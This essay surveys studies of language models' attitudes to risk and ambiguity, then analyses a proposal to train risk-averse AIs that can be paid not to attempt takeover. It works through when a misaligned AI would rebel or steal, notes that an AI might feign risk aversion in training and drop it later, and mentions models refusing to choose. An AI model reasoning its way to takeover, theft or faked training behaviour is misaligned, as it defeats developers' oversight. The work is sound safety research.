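Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on standard questions from behavioural economics. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering violated the axioms of expected utility less often than models that answered immediately. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When it chose between a sure payment and a gamble with stated odds, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value. It used the stated probabilities nearly as given and valued money almost linearly.

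The same model behaved differently when the odds were unknown. It chose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mix, in wording meant to favour neither. Tak and colleagues describe the result as near-complete ambiguity aversion. Together with its behaviour under known odds, this matches the ambiguity-averse agent in Grau-Moya and colleagues' thought experiment, which was indifferent to ordinary variance but refused the boxes with unfamiliar marbles.

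The result gives little information about how strong the aversion is. The two bets had equal expected values, so a model with a slight preference for known odds would pick the known bet every time, as would a model with a strong one. The students in the card experiment gave up 8.4% of their expected payoff for known odds. To get a comparable figure for a model, experimenters would have to raise the prize on the unknown mix until the model switched. A model that simply estimated the unknown mix to be unfavourable would also give these answers, unless the experimenter let it bet on the other colour, as in Ellsberg's urn. The model may also have learned the typical human answer from the many texts that discuss such urns.

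Prompts easily change these attitudes. When Tak and colleagues told a model to simulate mild fear, it never gambled. A prompt to simulate sadness made Qwen3-4B slightly more averse to ambiguity, while adding a "sadness" direction to its internal activations made it less averse, especially when the stakes were high.

Later training also changes models' attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that tuning a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The added caution persisted when the researchers changed the prompts, and it also appeared in the models' economic forecasts. They regard this as a trade-off, since an adviser who avoids all risks also misses worthwhile ones.

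Newer models nevertheless seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers count 9.49 as perfect neutrality, presumably because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token.

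Their explanation is that newer models calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Older models also came closer to risk neutrality when the format made this calculation easier, for example by showing all the sure amounts together or letting them reason before answering. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, which would explain why newer models' answers are also more stable. Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Its answers to the same question varied about ten times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly varied at all. Opus 5 was also more cautious than these models. The later Opus 5.5 refused to choose in a large share of cases.

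Even the models that look risk-neutral in the token game become cautious when the sums are large. In another test, each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average. The table shows roughly what share of that average each model would give up for a certain payoff.

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
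| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | Under 4% | Under 4% |

Testing GPT-5.6 Sol only on small bets would therefore lead to wrong predictions about its choices on large ones. Five of the nine models in the main comparison also changed their answers depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human.

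### From answers to conduct

It isn't clear that these results predict what a model does when it works as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not carry over to situations that matter for safety, and they leave to future work whether a model's risk profile predicts cheating on tasks or evading oversight. All their gambles had stated, even odds, so they didn't test how models respond to small chances of disaster or to unknown odds.

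Their more realistic scenarios show another difficulty. In one, a model chooses between two systems of oversight. The strict system lets it make a fixed share of decisions without review, while the loose one gives an even chance of 80 in 100 or 10 in 100. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14 in 100, although the loose system averages 45. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the 45 and rejected a fixed 34. On paper Opus 5 is the risk-averse model and the others are neutral. But Opus 5 explained its choice by the value of human oversight and doubts about a framework that might contain errors. If that explanation is accurate, the model wasn't paying to avoid variance, because it didn't regard extra autonomy as a gain in the first place. (Models' explanations are often unreliable, as Mikaelson and colleagues note.)

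A model can also fail to act on an explicitly stated risk. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) reports a test in which six models answered questions under a stated scoring rule. In the harshest version, a right answer scored nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. In generous versions, where even a random guess would have gained points on average, they still refused some questions. Answering too often under one rule and refusing too often under others looks more like a failure to apply the rules than a risk attitude. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better.

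Deployed agents usually have to estimate the odds from experience. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared 20 models on gambles with explicit odds and gambles known only through experience, and included a matched experiment with people. It found that reasoning models and conversational models behaved differently. Gambles known only through experience are closer to an agent's situation, but the task is still a choice between gambles.

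None of these studies followed a deployed agent that had real money, permissions or computing power to lose. The evidence therefore covers only how current language models answer questions, and any link between their answers and their actions remains a conjecture.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. This is meant as a second line of defence in case an AI is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Such an AI might try to seize control because it has nothing to lose. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, but a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment.

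A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and use this utility function for wealth w in dollars as their example:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}.$$

It ranks gambles exactly as the exponential utility discussed earlier does, with θ = $100. Utility starts at 0 and can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. An even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of

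$$-100\ln\!\left(\tfrac12e^{-1}+\tfrac12\right)\approx\$38 .$$

If we replace the $100 with unlimited resources, the first term in the brackets becomes zero and the certainty equivalent rises only to −100 ln(½), or about $69. An AI that gives a takeover a 50% chance of success, and expects to be left with nothing if it fails, would therefore rather have a guaranteed $70 than attempt the takeover.

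The AI must also believe it will receive the money. If it expects payment with probability q, accepting an offer of x dollars to cooperate has an expected utility of q(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which must exceed 0.5. The table gives the smallest whole-dollar offer that meets this condition.

| Chance of payment, in the AI's estimate | Offer needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $70 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 60% | $180 |
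| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough |

Forethought treats the $394 from the 51% case as the present value of a stream of wages, which comes to about 10 cents a day. The sums are so small that developers could pay a hundred times more to leave a wide margin for error. The AI's degree of risk aversion can also be far from its target. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the offer rises to about $3.94 million, which developers may still be able to afford for a very capable AI.

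Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals.

CARA was chosen partly because an agent with this utility function makes the same choices whether it owns $1 or $1 million. The agent therefore doesn't become bolder as its wages accumulate, and a trainer can grade its answers without knowing how much wealth it believes it has. It also satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so it avoids the reversals and money pumps to which CVaR agents are vulnerable.

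Forethought points out that this differs from the risk aversion in most reinforcement-learning work. A CVaR agent is cautious about its return, the score that training uses to adjust it. The proposal is for caution about resources, which an AI can use for whatever goals it ends up with. An AI could be trained to be cautious about its return and still want as many paperclips as possible, with no aversion to gambling for them.

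Applying CVaR to resources wouldn't limit the payment needed to deter a takeover either, because CVaR has no upper bound. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes consists of a 0.4 probability of failure and a 0.1 probability of success, so CVaR is a fifth of the prize. If the prize is the universe, the developers would have to offer a fifth of it, compared with $92 for the CARA agent.

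### Rewards and payments

Forethought describes several ways to train this attitude. Some use established techniques, such as writing risk aversion into the document that sets out how an AI should behave, or training it on answers to hypothetical gambles. A newer idea is to offer an AI many small lotteries with real prizes and reward the choices that a CARA agent would make. However, trainers need to know the odds as the AI sees them, so they can only use lotteries with clear probabilities. The AI might then be risk-averse "at the roulette table" but not when it considers rebelling, where the probabilities are unclear. Training on stated odds does not address this difference between risk and ambiguity.

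Another new method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, keeps the ordinary reward and adds payments. Trainers choose each payment so that the AI's utility from wealth rises by a fixed amount per point of reward. If each point adds 0.1 to utility, the first point brings $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. A tenth payment would have to raise utility to 1, which no amount of money can do, so real training would need a smaller step.

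Suppose the AI must choose between a sure 5 points, which earns $69, and an even chance of 9 points or none, which earns $115 on average. An AI that maximised expected money would gamble, but the gamble averages only 4.5 points, so training would push it towards the sure 5. Ordinary training for the highest expected reward therefore also favours choices that are risk-averse in money. Trainers don't need to know the AI's probabilities, because the environment supplies the real ones. The method has no effect if a task can end in only two possible scores, because the best choice is then the one most likely to get the higher score, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

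### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test offered a choice between "Cooperate", which had a better chance of a smaller prize, and "Rebel", which had a worse chance of a much larger one.

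| Training method | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's activations | 39% |

The effect appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, and in one Gemma and one Llama model. A separate model trained to judge answers rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right answer seems much easier than giving it. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports slightly different rates for the first three methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and mixed results for steering activations.

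The jump of 98 orders of magnitude in scale is less demanding than it seems. For the target agent, $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, so any larger prize is worth practically the same. A model can get many high-stakes questions right by choosing the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcome. In one medium-stakes question from the benchmark, both options risk a loss of $70,000, one with probability 0.14 and the other with probability 0.22. The riskier option has an average payoff nearly 50 times higher, but the CARA agent chooses the safer one because the possible loss outweighs everything else. A model following the simple rule would make the same choice without having learned how much risk to accept.

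A model that picks "Rebel" about 30% of the time isn't safe. If an AI faced ten such choices, each with an independent 30% chance of rebellion, it would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the learned caution is too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil risk aversion more broadly. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, which included the CARA formula, and trained four models to answer without the description as they would with it. The models trained on 960 open-ended situations, such as allocating research computing or choosing grants. None of these situations used the main test's format, a choice between two options with numerical odds.

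They then altered the test in four ways, including by making the model act through a software tool, replacing the numbers with words such as "likely", and asking it to divide a budget without a menu. Across these changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues. Without a menu, models trained by those methods often failed by committing the whole budget to the gamble. On the two Gemma models, however, those methods matched or beat character training. The Qwen figures for character training come from the best of twelve written characters, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

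The tool test resembles agent work more closely than a written answer does, though the choice is still staged. The version that uses words instead of numbers comes closest to testing ambiguity, but it makes the odds vague for both options, so it can't show how a model chooses between vague odds and clear ones.

Character training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which might matter for the proposal because some of the payments would come years later. In a test close to the indifference point, one Gemma model rejected every favourable gamble, although the target agent would have accepted them. Training had made this model more risk-averse than the target agent, which isn't automatically safe, as the $10 theft shows.

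### Objections to the proposal

CARA can make an agent less useful. An AI that values an even chance of $100 at $38 won't pay $40 for it. Because the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up under CARA, the AI values 100 such chances at $3,800. It therefore won't pay $4,000 for them, although it would gain $1,000 on average and lose money only about 2% of the time. Forethought counts this as an advantage, since the AI can't reason its way to risk neutrality by considering many repetitions. The same trait would be expensive in a business. The reply is that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own wealth. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with an AI.

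Paying an AI works best where people can judge the results. A misaligned AI doing safety research gets paid for work that looks good, whether or not it is good. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, and bonuses that arrive once people can evaluate the research. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 payment rises to about $633 if the AI has to wait five years. Delayed bonuses help if someone can eventually tell good research from bad, and if the AI believes that its employers will still be around to pay.

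Some AIs might also disobey to avoid a tiny risk. The example AI would turn down unlimited wealth that came with a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 it couldn't cover, because exponential utility gives large losses so much weight. If such an AI cared only about human welfare, it might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA fits better with an AI whose main aim is to follow instructions within rules.

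Another worry is that caution would remove early warnings. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success, fail, and alert everyone, whereas a risk-averse one would wait until it was almost sure to win. Defenders of the proposal answer that relying on failed takeovers means accepting that some may succeed, and that developers could instead pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals, for example by giving it $1,000 to spend freely and seeing what it buys. But a failed takeover would probably convince the public more than a paid confession, and a very cautious AI might not risk confessing at all. The strength of this objection depends largely on how likely the early attempts are to fail.

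Payments cannot deter an AI that is sure its rebellion would succeed. An AI that fully trusted a payment of $800 would get a utility of 0.9997 from it, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. If it had only 90% trust in the payment, the threshold would fall to just under 90%, and no larger offer could raise it above 90%. Forethought concedes that the scheme fails for extremely powerful AIs, but hopes that weaker ones will come first, accept deals, and help to align their successors.

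The most serious doubt is whether risk aversion would survive in a misaligned AI, since an AI that already has long-term goals could imitate it during training and drop it afterwards. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is a simple trait that an AI could learn before it is able to deceive its trainers, and they cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. They also note that many different goals and degrees of caution would suffice. These are reasons to try the method, but further training on a similarly small number of examples might remove the trait.

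### An illustration with unknown odds

The payment calculations give the AI a single probability for a successful takeover and another for payment. An ambiguity-averse AI might hold a range for each. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI has the same CARA utility function but follows the maxmin rule, and it puts the probability that a takeover would succeed between 0.3 and 0.9. It therefore rates takeover at 0.3, and a certain $36 is enough to deter it. An AI with a single estimate of 0.6, the middle of the range, would require $92. So far, ambiguity aversion makes the AI easier to deter.

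Now suppose the developers promise $70, and the AI thinks the probability that they will pay is between 0.2 and 0.9. A payment of $70 has a utility of 0.50, so the lowest expected utility of cooperating is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. The AI prefers takeover, which still rates 0.3. A larger offer wouldn't help, because even unlimited wealth would rate only 0.2. An AI that used single probabilities within the same ranges, 0.4 for a successful takeover and 0.85 for payment, would accept the $70, because cooperating would have an expected utility of 0.43 and takeover 0.40.

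Ambiguity aversion thus favours whichever option has the better worst case, much as it favours familiar actions over untried ones. An AI may know its own abilities fairly well but have little idea whether people keep promises to machines. To persuade the maxmin AI with an offer of $70, the developers would have to raise its lowest estimate of the chance of payment from 20% to about 60%. With an offer of $394, they would need to raise it only to about 31%.

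Many of the measures Forethought suggests would serve this purpose, including a public record of payments made, separate channels in which developers never make false offers, and a trust with a legal duty to pay. Fake offers in tests would have the opposite effect. If larger models share Qwen3-4B's preference for known odds, and if that preference is strong, the reliability of the promise could matter more than the size of the payment or how risk-averse the AI is.
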